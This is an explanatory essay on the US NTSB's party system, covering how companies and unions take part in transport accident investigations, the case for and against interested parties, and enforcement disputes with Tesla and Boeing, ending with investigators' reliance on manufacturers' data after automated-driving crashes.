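# The NTSB party system and industry participation in AI incident investigations

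## How companies and unions take part in an NTSB investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, or "the Board") is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent future ones. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress created it within the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) explains that the investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency because an accident may expose failings in the department's broad operating and regulatory work. The Board has no power to regulate, so it cannot ground an aircraft type or order an airline to retrain its pilots. It can only make recommendations,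 and by its own count recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed.

The Board's independence now has weaker legal protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had kept presidents from removing members of independent agencies at will, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but the Board has a similar design. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and it is hard to see why they would be safer from removal. The Board also has vacancies. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported in August that Graham's departure would leave three members unless another took a seat before 2 October.

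The Board is also small, with about 400 employees to handle some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 accidents in other modes, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, a short public account updated in March 2025. To supplement its staff, it lets organisations connected to an accident join the investigation as parties and supply technical experts, who then report to the NTSB. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, the unions that represent pilots and mechanics, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. The result may affect the finances or reputation of several parties, which is why the arrangement has critics as well as defenders.

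### Naming the parties

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching runway 33 at Washington's National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. After an accident of this size, the NTSB sends a "go-team" of investigators whose specialities match the accident, a Board member who acts as spokesperson, and a senior career official, the investigator-in-charge, who runs the investigation. The work at the scene typically lasts four to ten days, according to the agency's guidance for companies, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (revised August 2024).

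Under part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), NTSB investigators may enter the accident site, copy relevant records of any date, take possession of wreckage, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. The NTSB alone decides how and when evidence is tested. So a company cannot keep its files from investigators by declining to become a party. Party status gives the NTSB access to engineers, pilots and mechanics who can explain the files and who know what else to ask for.

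The investigator-in-charge names the parties at the organisational meeting, the first gathering on the scene. Under section 831.11 of the Code, an organisation can be named only if its "employees, functions, activities, or products" were involved in the accident and it can provide suitably qualified technical staff who will actively assist. An organisation that meets both conditions is still not entitled to party status, because the section leaves the choice to the investigator-in-charge.

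Only the FAA takes part in aviation cases by right. The right comes from statute: Congress requires the NTSB to provide for the FAA's participation when the FAA needs it to carry out its own duties, and the FAA is the agency that would have to change a rule, an air traffic procedure or an aircraft's certification in response to what investigators find. The seat carries no extra privileges. The FAA works under the same limits as other parties and has no part in determining probable cause. (The Coast Guard has a comparable automatic place in marine investigations.)

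The same section restricts whom a party may send. No representative may hold a legal position or also represent claimants or insurers. "To the extent practicable", a representative may not have been directly involved in the accident, so an airline should not send the mechanic who last worked on the aircraft. When the NTSB rewrote these rules, it explained in *Investigation Procedures* (2017) that the limit on involved staff was meant to protect independence and also covers federal employees. It did not exclude officials who also do enforcement work because it had found a flat ban impracticable, but it often asks their agencies to keep that work separate from their role in the investigation.

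Victims' families are not on this list. In the same rulemaking, the National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation, a families' organisation, asked the NTSB to admit family groups as technical experts, partly to offset industry's influence among the parties. The NTSB refused because it said such groups lack the kind of technical expertise its investigations require. It has a separate division that informs families about progress. The rules are a little lopsided, since they exclude people who would sue or insure a manufacturer but let the manufacturer take part through its engineers.

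### What the parties agree to

Each representative signs a party agreement, the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, on joining. Its central promise is that neither the representative nor the organisation will withhold any information about the accident or relevant in any way to the investigation. Signatories also certify that they are taking part to assist a safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. They accept that the facts may eventually be used in court, and they waive any later claim of privilege, in lawsuits over the accident, for material they received through the investigation. Employees of other federal agencies have the same obligations but do not sign. An airline association and two pilots' unions opposed this exemption in their comments on the NTSB's 2014 draft of the current rules.

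Under section 831.11, a party that reviews its own processes because of the accident must tell the investigator-in-charge what kind of review it is and hand over the findings, both in a timely manner. The party must mark any legally privileged material in the findings, and the NTSB then decides whether that material is relevant and whether the investigation requires its disclosure. The NTSB had first proposed that parties get approval before starting a review that overlapped with its work. Boeing, Textron and GE objected that waiting for approval could delay safety fixes, and the NTSB dropped that requirement but kept the duty to report.

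The NTSB's paperwork is stricter than the current rule on sharing information inside a company. A copy of the party form on the NTSB's data site comes with rules dated April 2010, and the attached guidance forbids representatives to pass anything to colleagues outside the investigation without the investigator-in-charge's approval. The 2017 rule lets a party pass information to people in its own organisation who need it to address a safety issue, but the party must tell the investigator-in-charge about any resulting safety improvement before making it. Sharing for any other purpose still needs approval. FindLaw's *Provision and dissemination of investigative information*, a copy of the section current to January 2025, has the newer wording. The agency's 2024 media guidance still quotes a sentence from the superseded version, so a company that relied on the guidance alone could easily think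 itself more restricted than it is.

The old and new documents agree on public comment. Parties may not release investigative information before the NTSB does, and they may not comment on possible findings, including the cause, until the Board has adopted its final report. The NTSB tells spokespeople that a company can generally still say what it could have said the day before the accident. An airline may give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection, but it may not say that the aircraft had no maintenance issues relevant to the accident, because investigators have not yet determined that. A manufacturer may describe its equipment in general terms but may not insist that the equipment played no harmful role, or hint that the crew did something wrong. The NTSB says it wants to limit "spin" and stop one party from provoking another into replying in kind.

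Under section 831.11, the NTSB can suspend or revoke the status of a party that fails to follow its assigned duties and instructions, withholds information, or otherwise acts in a way "prejudicial or disruptive to an investigation". It can do the same if a party fails to sign the agreement on time or sends a lawyer. United Airlines wanted a hearing before a third party, such as a federal judge, before any removal. The NTSB declined, arguing that party status is not a property interest that would require due process, and said removal was a last resort that it had rarely needed. It revoked Tesla's party status in 2018. In 2024 it let Boeing remain a party but cut off the company's access to investigative information. The agency can also impose civil penalties for breaches of certain parts of its statute, but the maximum in the 2022 edition of the Code was $1,850, a trivial amount for an aircraft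 manufacturer.

### Establishing the facts

The investigators divide the work among specialist groups, each chaired by an NTSB investigator. In *Preventing the Next Tragedy*, Francis (2026) reports for the pilots' union that the Potomac investigation had 13 groups, covering subjects such as aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance. Parties get members only on the groups where their knowledge is useful. Except in extremely rare circumstances, they may not send outside consultants, because the NTSB wants the party's own familiarity with its product or operation. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* estimates that a major investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties.

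A group member who learns something must tell the group's chair at once, and the chair passes it to the investigator-in-charge. The member may tell the coordinator who leads their party's delegation only after the chair knows. At the end of each working day, the coordinators and chairs typically hold a progress meeting, which lawyers, journalists and company press officers may not attend.

Before group members go home, they complete a joint set of field notes containing the facts they have gathered, with photographs and records attached. Every member reviews and signs the notes. A member who still disagrees after discussion signs to confirm general agreement and writes the specific objection into the notes. For example, a Boeing engineer who thought a measurement was wrong could keep that objection on record but could not block the notes.

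The chair later turns the notes into a factual report and sends a draft to the group. The parties check its technical statements against what they know of their own equipment and procedures, the job for which the party system is best suited. The chair is responsible for the final text and does not need the group's consent, though a party that still disputes a fact can raise it at a formal technical review meeting. The NTSB then places the factual reports in the public docket, the published file of evidence, on the first day of a public hearing or, if there is no hearing, in a release from its headquarters.

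The NTSB held a hearing in the Potomac investigation, taking about 33 hours of testimony over three days in the summer of 2025. The television station KTVZ listed the Army, the FAA and PSA Airlines among the parties represented. The Board had already issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA on 7 March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision, because it had found too little separation between helicopters on one route along the river and aircraft using runway 33. The Board does not have to determine probable cause before it warns of a hazard.

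### Analysis and the vote

Once the facts are on file, NTSB staff analyse the evidence and draft the report without the parties. Each party may still file a party submission, a written argument for the findings, probable cause and safety recommendations it thinks the evidence supports. The investigator-in-charge sets the deadline. Each party sends its submission to all the others, and the NTSB adds it to the docket, so an airline that blames a manufacturer has to do so publicly.

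Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, proposed that parties should see the draft report, including its analytical conclusions, before the Board schedules a meeting. International practice is a partial model, since foreign governments that take part in an investigation receive the draft and often consult their technical advisers on it. In 2017 the NTSB declined to write the proposal into its rules but said it would share drafts where it judged that doing so would benefit an investigation.

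Board members make the final decision, usually 12 to 18 months after the accident. In the Potomac case they met on 27 January 2026, just under a year after the collision. Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, said that the law required an open meeting and that members and staff were discussing the draft report together for the first time. Parties and families may watch such a meeting but cannot address the Board. AVweb's *NTSB: DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable* reports that the members adopted a probable cause and 50 new recommendations. They found that systemic failures by two parties to the investigation, the Army and the FAA (which was a party by right), had contributed to the collision, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

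Experts with a stake in the outcome are meant to help establish the facts but not decide what they mean. In practice, the two jobs are harder to separate than the procedure implies, because someone has to choose which facts to collect. Group members who sign the field notes confirm that the notes are accurate and review whether the scope of the group's work was adequate. During that review, an engineer who knows where a design is weak can point investigators to the weakness or keep quiet about it.

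## The arguments for and against admitting companies with a stake in the outcome

Supporters and critics of the party system disagree about whether an engineer from a participating company will disclose weaknesses in its product. Supporters expect professional habit and the presence of rival companies to bring most weaknesses out, and they add that the NTSB could not manage without the engineer anyway. Critics reply that an employee whose company is about to face lawsuits has good reason to keep quiet, and that investigators who depend on the employee's knowledge may never notice what was left out.

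### A small staff and a large caseload

In *Remarks of Jim Hall*, Hall (1998), then the NTSB's chairman, defended the party system to a meeting of aviation lawyers. He started from the premise that everyone has an overriding interest in safety and wants to know what happened. His stronger argument was practical. A few pilots and engineers could once explain almost any crash, he said, but aircraft and air traffic systems had become much more complicated since the Boeing 707. He doubted that the NTSB, which had about as many staff then as it does now, could finish its work promptly without the parties' specialists unless its resources grew greatly.

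The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the agency had 416 staff in September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal 2024 after retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. The aviation office had the equivalent of 118 full-time staff. The agency now reports more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year across all modes of transport, plus about 450 foreign ones. The domestic figure is lower than the round numbers in its public account of the party system. In the year to September 2025, the aviation office issued 1,182 reports that only determined a probable cause and six that led to safety recommendations.

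More money would ease the shortage, but investigators would still need the parties. A manufacturer's engineers know why a valve is shaped the way it is, which earlier version had problems and where the test records are. A government agency could hardly employ people with that knowledge for every aircraft in service.

Defenders also say that the system speeds up repairs, because the people who learn of a defect are the ones who can redesign the part. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (December 1999) reports that Hall's example was a flaw in the rudder system of the Boeing 737. Boeing found in its own tests that the system could jam, took the result to investigators, and paid well over $100 million for a redesign and retrofit. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for families of air crash victims, credited Boeing with honesty in that case but objected that the public should not have to rely on a defendant's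 good faith.

The shortage of staff also limits the NTSB's ability to supervise the people it borrows. *Fly By*, by Featherston and Sterman with the Arnolt Center for Investigative Reporting, reviewed the published reports on fatal aviation accidents from 2015 to 2023 and found that in an average year the NTSB did not travel to at least 21.8% of them, leaving the work at the scene to the FAA or others. That average includes 2020, when the agency did not travel to 77.3%, citing the pandemic. If the figure is a simple mean of nine yearly rates, the other eight years average about 15%.

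The crashes that investigators skip tend to involve small aircraft, and an investigator's absence does not prove that the NTSB got the cause wrong. Joe Sedor, an NTSB official, told the reporters that the agency never delegates an investigation, while John Goglia, a former Board member, thought the agency risked missing critical details. It is also unclear whether attendance is getting worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, from January 2007, cites the agency's estimates that investigators went to 75% of fatal airplane crashes in 2001 and 62% in 2005. Still, having fewer investigators makes the NTSB more dependent on the parties and less able to check their work.

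### Rival parties and USAir 427

Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had chaired the House aviation subcommittee, told Salon that the parties' conflicts of interest keep an investigation honest. Almost every participant fears blame, so a party that pushes the inquiry in one direction has to convince others who are pushing back. Hall called this a healthy tension.

The crash of USAir flight 427 is a good test of these arguments. On 8 September 1994 the Boeing 737 flew into the turbulent wake of another aircraft near Pittsburgh. Its rudder swung fully to the left, and it rolled and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people aboard. The parties agreed that the rudder had moved but disagreed about why. A hydraulic power control unit moves the 737's rudder, and the valve inside it has a primary and a secondary slide. If the secondary slide jams and the primary slide travels too far, the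 rudder can move the opposite way from the pilot's pedals.

AVweb's *USAir 427* summarizes the submissions that the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the airline (by then US Airways) and Boeing filed in 1997. The Board adopted its finding in 1999.

| | Why the rudder moved | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| ALPA | The secondary slide jammed and the primary slide travelled too far | The 737's rudder design, which did not meet current certification rules |
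| US Airways | The rudder moved without a command or reversed | The aircraft, and Boeing's failure to warn of a speed below which pilots could not counter a full rudder deflection |
| Boeing | The evidence was insufficient, but a pilot's input was plausible | Undetermined, though pilots needed training for large upsets |
| NTSB | The secondary slide most likely jammed and the primary slide travelled too far, sending the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command | The rudder's control valve |

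Each party gave an account that cleared its own people or product. The Board's finding, in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, came closest to the union's account. Boeing had argued that the Board needs "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence to call a theory a probable cause, but the Board settled for "most likely". This supports Mineta's argument, because the largest company in the investigation did not get its way, and the other parties put on record a limit on the aircraft's controls that US Airways said Boeing had never told it about.

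But the union and the airline both gained from blaming the valve, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was at fault. Investigators could not settle the matter from the flight data alone. In an addendum to its submission, later put online (ALPA, 2012), the union described a similar upset on an Eastwind Airlines 737. NTSB staff reproduced the recorded movements in a simulation by assuming a jammed valve. Boeing reproduced them by assuming a pilot's rudder input and a fault in the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections. ALPA preferred the NTSB's version because matching the data required the rudder to move at the rate a jam would produce. Rival parties can supply competing explanations, but the NTSB needs its own engineers to choose between them. By the NTSB's account, this was the longest aviation investigation in its history up to then.

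Rivalry between companies also does little to speed disclosure when they have the same reason to delay it. After United Airlines flight 585, another 737, crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, key rudder parts went missing for months and turned up at a United facility in San Francisco. The NTSB thought this was an honest mistake. But Salon also reported that Boeing and United found rudder problems on another 737 during routine maintenance and did not tell the NTSB until they had a chance to run tests. The agency publicly criticised them for this. The Board at first could not determine why flight 585 had crashed. According to the NTSB, the accident stayed on its short list of unexplained airliner crashes until 2001, when the Board adopted a revised report.

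### Lawsuits and the factual record

A crash can cost the companies involved hundreds of millions of dollars in damages. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator in private practice, told Salon that party members prepare for litigation while they serve, and that the information they exchange gives them an advantage in court. Asked whether he had encountered deliberate delays, shadings or misleading statements from them, he answered "All the time". Salon printed no specific case from him, so his account is one experienced insider's opinion and doesn't establish how often this happened.

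Green and Pounian (2016), in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, object that a manufacturer may take apart the wreckage of its own aircraft or run tests that the NTSB will rely on, while victims' families may not even send an observer. The families may wait more than a year to see the evidence as the deadline for a lawsuit approaches. Excluding the parties from the analysis does not fully answer this objection, because they have already helped to assemble the facts. Green and Pounian have a stake too, since they work for a firm that sues airlines and manufacturers, but they concede that the NTSB may need the party system.

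Congress tried to keep investigations and lawsuits apart through section 1154 of title 49 of the US Code, which bars litigants from using any part of the Board's accident report, including the probable cause, in a civil action for damages. The bar does not cover the separate factual reports that investigators place in the public docket, which the NTSB treats as available to litigants, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. If the Board blames a valve, for example, a jury may never hear that finding but may see measurements of the valve from a group that included the manufacturer's engineer, whose company will have had months to study them.

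The same separation makes a finding hard to challenge. Georgina Joshi and her four passengers died in 2006 when the light aircraft she was flying hit trees near Bloomington, Indiana. The NTSB concluded that she had descended too low. Her father hired engineers, who concluded that she had manoeuvred to avoid another aircraft. He sued the FAA, which had been a party to the investigation, and the government settled. The NTSB examined the engineers' work, faulted their method and declined to change its finding. Green and Pounian recount that a federal appeals court then held that it could not review the decision, because a probable cause finding has no legal consequences. The court did not count the reputational and emotional harm her father described as a legal consequence.

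### The fuel-tank study and TWA 800

The best-documented failure of disclosure from this period concerns a March 1980 study by Boeing's military division of overheating centre fuel tanks in the E-4B, a military version of the 747. The division reported a potential safety problem under certain circumstances and recommended precautions, such as flying with that tank empty, but no change to the aircraft. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's audit office to Senator Charles Grassley, traces what happened to the study.

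TWA flight 800, a 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Boeing became a party to the investigation, and the NTSB asked it to search its records for heating problems in centre fuel tanks. Its commercial division replied that the company had no data from tests of heat build-up in the 747's tank. NTSB officials also told GAO that Boeing had at first said the temperature in the tank could not rise above a certain level, a claim it backed away from after tests.

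In December 1997 a librarian at a Boeing military site in Oklahoma found the study during a clear-out. The military division decided it belonged to the Air Force and handed it over. Officials at the NTSB and Boeing's commercial division said they first heard of it in March 1999, at an Air Force meeting about the E-4B's tanks. The NTSB asked for the whole study but received a summary. It obtained the full text in June 1999, after Grassley's subcommittee intervened.

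The GAO letter does not establish that anyone deliberately withheld the study, although Salon and others wrote that Boeing had withheld it. Boeing's commercial officials admitted that the company should have found the study in 1996 and blamed human error for an incomplete search. Officials of both divisions said that, to their knowledge, nobody had withheld it intentionally. The Air Force gave a similar denial and said it regarded the study as an operational matter. GAO recorded these denials without ruling on intent, though Grassley said its investigators had found no evidence of a conspiracy. Boeing overstated GAO's findings in a news release whose headline said GAO had found that the company did not withhold the report.

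The effect of the delay is uncertain. The NTSB's chairman and its aviation safety director told GAO that the study would have saved valuable time. Boeing's chairman said it would not have changed the outcome, and in CBS News' *Flight 800 Paper Trail* a Boeing spokesman said that the E-4B had more air conditioning units than the 747 and burned a different fuel. The NTSB issued fuel-tank recommendations in December 1996, so after the crash the study could have brought those forward by five months at most. It might have mattered more in 1990, when the centre tank of a 737 exploded at Manila. The two NTSB officials thought the study might have led to earlier recommendations then.

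Rivalry between the parties could not have helped here, because no other party knew the document existed. The honesty of Boeing's representatives would not have been enough either, because an engineer can pass on a false assurance in good faith if someone else has searched the files badly.

### Conflict of interest and capture

The TWA case shows a conflict of interest and a serious failure, but it does not show that Boeing had captured the NTSB. A conflict of interest exists when a participant has a stake that could bias it, so a pending lawsuit or the prospect of an expensive redesign is enough to establish one. Capture is a lasting bias in the public body. Showing it would require a pattern across many cases, such as Board members regularly softening staff drafts after companies lobbied them, or investigators repeatedly dropping lines of inquiry that threatened a frequent party.

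One case comes close to the first kind of evidence. After American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, both the airline and Airbus, the aircraft's manufacturer, put intense pressure on Board members, according to Ellen Engleman Conners, the chairman at the time. She said that lobbying had delayed investigations without changing their outcome. Yet the Congressional Research Service notes that the Board, with two members dissenting, reordered the causes its staff had proposed, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to American's pilot training. The majority said the new order better matched the report's new recommendations. The change is hard to describe as a tilt towards industry, because it helped American and hurt Airbus, and one vote is not enough to show a pattern.

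The NTSB has also ruled against powerful parties, as it did in the USAir 427 investigation. In 2025 it attributed the loss of a door plug from an Alaska Airlines 737 to Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers adequately. Such findings make crude capture unlikely, but there could still be a subtler kind, in which the NTSB asks only for changes it expects others to accept. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics had this worry about an NTSB programme for consulting transport agencies while it drafted recommendations. Milder recommendations would be accepted more often, so the NTSB's 82% acceptance rate is poor evidence of its independence.

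### RAND's study and the rival reforms

Hall asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to review the party system because TWA 800 and other difficult investigations had strained it. The study cost $400,000, according to Salon, and RAND describes it as the most comprehensive examination of the agency up to then. It included a staff survey. Cynthia Lebow, who led the project, told Congress in 1999 that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42, and that 40% of the most experienced employees reported doing no training.

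The RAND report *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system works well under most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest may jeopardise an investigation's integrity or appear to. It also identified the NTSB's own weaknesses, including poor training, equipment and control of information, as a serious threat. It recommended that the NTSB state causes more fully, manage staff and resources better, and use impartial experts much more. As a first step, the NTSB was to survey federal laboratories, universities and independent companies for useful expertise and make formal agreements with them. RAND wanted such experts to be an integral part of investigations rather than play the supporting role they then had.

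The NTSB adopted part of this. The Congressional Research Service found that by 2007 the agency had formal agreements with NASA, worked closely with several military laboratories and routinely consulted academics. But these experts still mostly supported investigations from outside and were less involved than manufacturers, airlines and unions. The NTSB also opened a training academy in 2003, though auditors estimated that classes filled less than 10% of available classroom time in fiscal 2005.

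Outside laboratories would be most useful where the dispute is about a test, as with the 737's valve, because they can repeat a company's experiment. They would not have solved the TWA problem, since an independent expert cannot easily know which old experiment to ask for. Lebow named the Air Force among the institutions that could reduce the NTSB's reliance on industry, but the Air Force had commissioned the 1980 study and did not think it relevant to the crash.

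A civil aviation commission under Mineta had proposed letting the parties contribute to the analysis, arguing that they had useful technical input and that "everyone's confidence would go up". Hall replied that the parties' confidence would rise but everyone outside the process would become more suspicious. He was probably right. A company can correct a technical mistake by commenting on a draft, as the NTSB has since allowed in some cases, without having a say in the conclusion.

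O'Reilly wanted experts hired by victims' families to join investigations, and claimed they had often found evidence the parties missed. Lebow told Salon that admitting them would make lawyers rush to sign up clients, and she shared the NTSB's doubts about families' technical expertise. Carl Vogt, a former NTSB chairman, added that the agency's task is to find out what happened, not who is liable. These are fair objections to making claimants full participants, but they are weaker against letting a technically qualified observer for the families watch a manufacturer take apart its own wreckage. Allowing such an observer would address much of Green and Pounian's complaint.

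## Whether the NTSB can hold companies to the rules

A biased party does less harm if the NTSB can make it follow the rules. The agency's heaviest penalty is removing a company from the investigation, which it did to Tesla in 2018. In 2024 it considered removing Boeing but decided not to.

### Tesla and the Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, entered the paved wedge before an exit ramp and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The crash killed the driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer. He had been using Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation.

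Tesla began commenting within days, according to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018). On 27 March the company wrote that it had not yet retrieved the car's logs and would share no more details until the investigation ended. Three days later it said that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before impact. After the NTSB complained, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied on Twitter that the agency was only an advisory body and that Tesla would always release critical crash data immediately.

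On 6 April Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told Musk by phone that the agency typically revokes the status of parties that break its rules. Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. Four days later Tesla issued a statement saying that Huang had known Autopilot was unreliable at that spot and that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. In a letter to Musk dated 12 April, the NTSB (2018) objected that the statement was incomplete and that it speculated about the cause. The agency also confirmed that Sumwalt had told Musk on 11 April that Tesla was no longer a party.

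Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla announced late on 11 April that it had chosen to withdraw. Tesla said the agreement barred it from releasing information about Autopilot, a restriction it thought harmed public safety. Korosec (2018) covered the withdrawal for Fortune, then updated the article to add that the NTSB had told Tesla it was being removed. Tesla's explanation is weak because the agreement contained the same restriction five days earlier, when Musk asked to remain a party.

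The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The Board did not announce its findings until February 2020, almost two years after the crash, and Tesla's customers were driving with Autopilot the whole time. Sumwalt replied that nothing in the agreement prevents a company from acting quickly against a threat to the public (quoted in The Truth About Cars, 2018). He was right at least about the statement of 10 April, which defended Tesla against blame and did not warn other drivers of a hazard.

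By leaving, Tesla lost early access to what investigators were finding. The NTSB still expected the company to answer requests for data, according to its news release (reprinted in AutoConnectedCar, 2018), and could issue subpoenas if Tesla refused. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* confirms that investigators used performance data from the car, and CollisionWeek (2020) reports that the car's memory card held a log of the last ten seconds. The penalty also applied to only one case. Sumwalt's letter said the NTSB looked forward to working with Tesla on two other investigations, into a crash in Culver City and a battery fire in Lake Forest.

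In the end, the Board agreed with part of Tesla's argument. It found that Huang had not responded because he was relying too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and that damage to the barrier's cushioning had made his injuries worse. It also found that Autopilot had steered the car into the wedge because of the system's limitations, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers had contributed to the crash. In its statement of 10 April, Tesla had mentioned only the driver's part in the crash.

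### Boeing and the door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 Max 9 on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. In March Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of everyone on the factory's door crew, or any record of who had opened and refitted the panel. Boeing then supplied the names, but said it had found no record of the work and that its employees had probably never made one. If no record was made, neither a party agreement nor a subpoena could have obtained it. But the names did exist, and Boeing had not provided a full list in two months despite promising to withhold nothing.

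The dispute that led to sanctions was over Boeing's public statements about investigations. On 25 June, Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, discussed the accident at a press briefing without the NTSB's knowledge. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that she had released non-public information and speculated about causes. A week before the briefing, Boeing's chief engineer had also said that a Southwest Airlines 737's unusual rolling motion had nothing to do with design or manufacturing. The NTSB was still investigating that event and had not ruled out either. The agency had sent Boeing a written warning in March.

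The NTSB also complained in the letter that some of what Lund told journalists was "either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB". It did not say how much was inaccurate and how much was unknown, so the briefing does not prove that Boeing hid evidence. But if any of the new information was accurate, investigators learned of it only because an executive broke the rule against talking to the press. That rule protects the investigation from spin, but it can also keep the NTSB from noticing that a party has told it too little.

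The NTSB imposed several penalties at once:

- Boeing lost access to the information the agency produced while establishing the facts.
- Boeing could not take part as a party in the investigative hearing on 6 and 7 August, so it could not question other participants.
- The agency would subpoena Boeing's witnesses for the hearing. It also planned to interview Lund and expected her to attend.
- The agency reported the breach to the Justice Department.

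The last of these was potentially the most serious, because in May 2024 the Justice Department had told a judge that Boeing violated a 2021 settlement that let it avoid prosecution over two fatal 737 Max crashes. NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) says the agency would give details of the leak to the department's Fraud Division. Prosecutors had until 7 July to say how they would proceed. Few companies that break a party agreement will be waiting for a similar decision from prosecutors, so the NTSB cannot count on having this threat.

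ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* reports that the NTSB could not fine Boeing because it has no enforcement authority. The NTSB's statute does include small civil penalties, but they would not have deterred Boeing even if they applied to a press briefing.

The NTSB did not explain in its letter why it let Boeing remain a party. ABC News suggested that the agency may have wanted to keep access to the expertise of Boeing's employees. It is also fairly clear from the letter that the arrangement had another advantage, since Boeing lost the main benefits of party status but still had to obey the agreement, including its limits on public comment. Expelling Boeing would have weakened the NTSB's control over what the company said publicly. After Tesla lost its party status, it accused the agency of caring more about headlines than safety, and Musk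 defended Autopilot on television the next day.

After sanctioning Boeing, the Board still faulted the company's training and supervision of its workers in its 2025 findings. It also found that weak FAA surveillance had contributed to the accident.

### Cars whose data only the maker can read

Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, which the NTSB can read in its own laboratory. Cars with automated driving features have no equivalent. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing its driver in the first fatal US crash of a partly automated car. The car stored a detailed log, but no commercial tool could read it, so investigators "had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software", the NTSB wrote. Tesla downloaded 53 kinds of measurements from the 42 hours before the crash. They showed that Autopilot had been on for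 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, and that the system had never detected the truck.

Investigators depended even more on the developer after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The vehicle, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system, had an Uber employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists only three members of the group that studied the system: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor recordings.

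The investigators used this to build a timeline. Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, as Uber had designed it to do, delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm.

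The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how investigators checked some of the facts using sources outside Uber. Volvo's own modules had recorded the car's motion around the time of impact, and their data agreed with Uber's. Police obtained streaming-service records showing that the operator's account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. But the NTSB had to trust Uber's data on how the software had classified the pedestrian.

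There is no sign that Uber doctored anything, and the data exposed serious flaws in its design. The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. But Uber and Volvo also supplied simulations that helped their own cases. Volvo reported that its emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Uber reported that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The companies' different interests gave investigators some protection, but neither company could easily check the other's proprietary system.

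The latest major case involves BlueCruise, Ford's system for driving hands-free on certain highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB named Ford and the San Antonio police as parties to the San Antonio investigation. It released the evidence from both investigations in June 2025 and issued a single final report on the two crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report states that without Ford's help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

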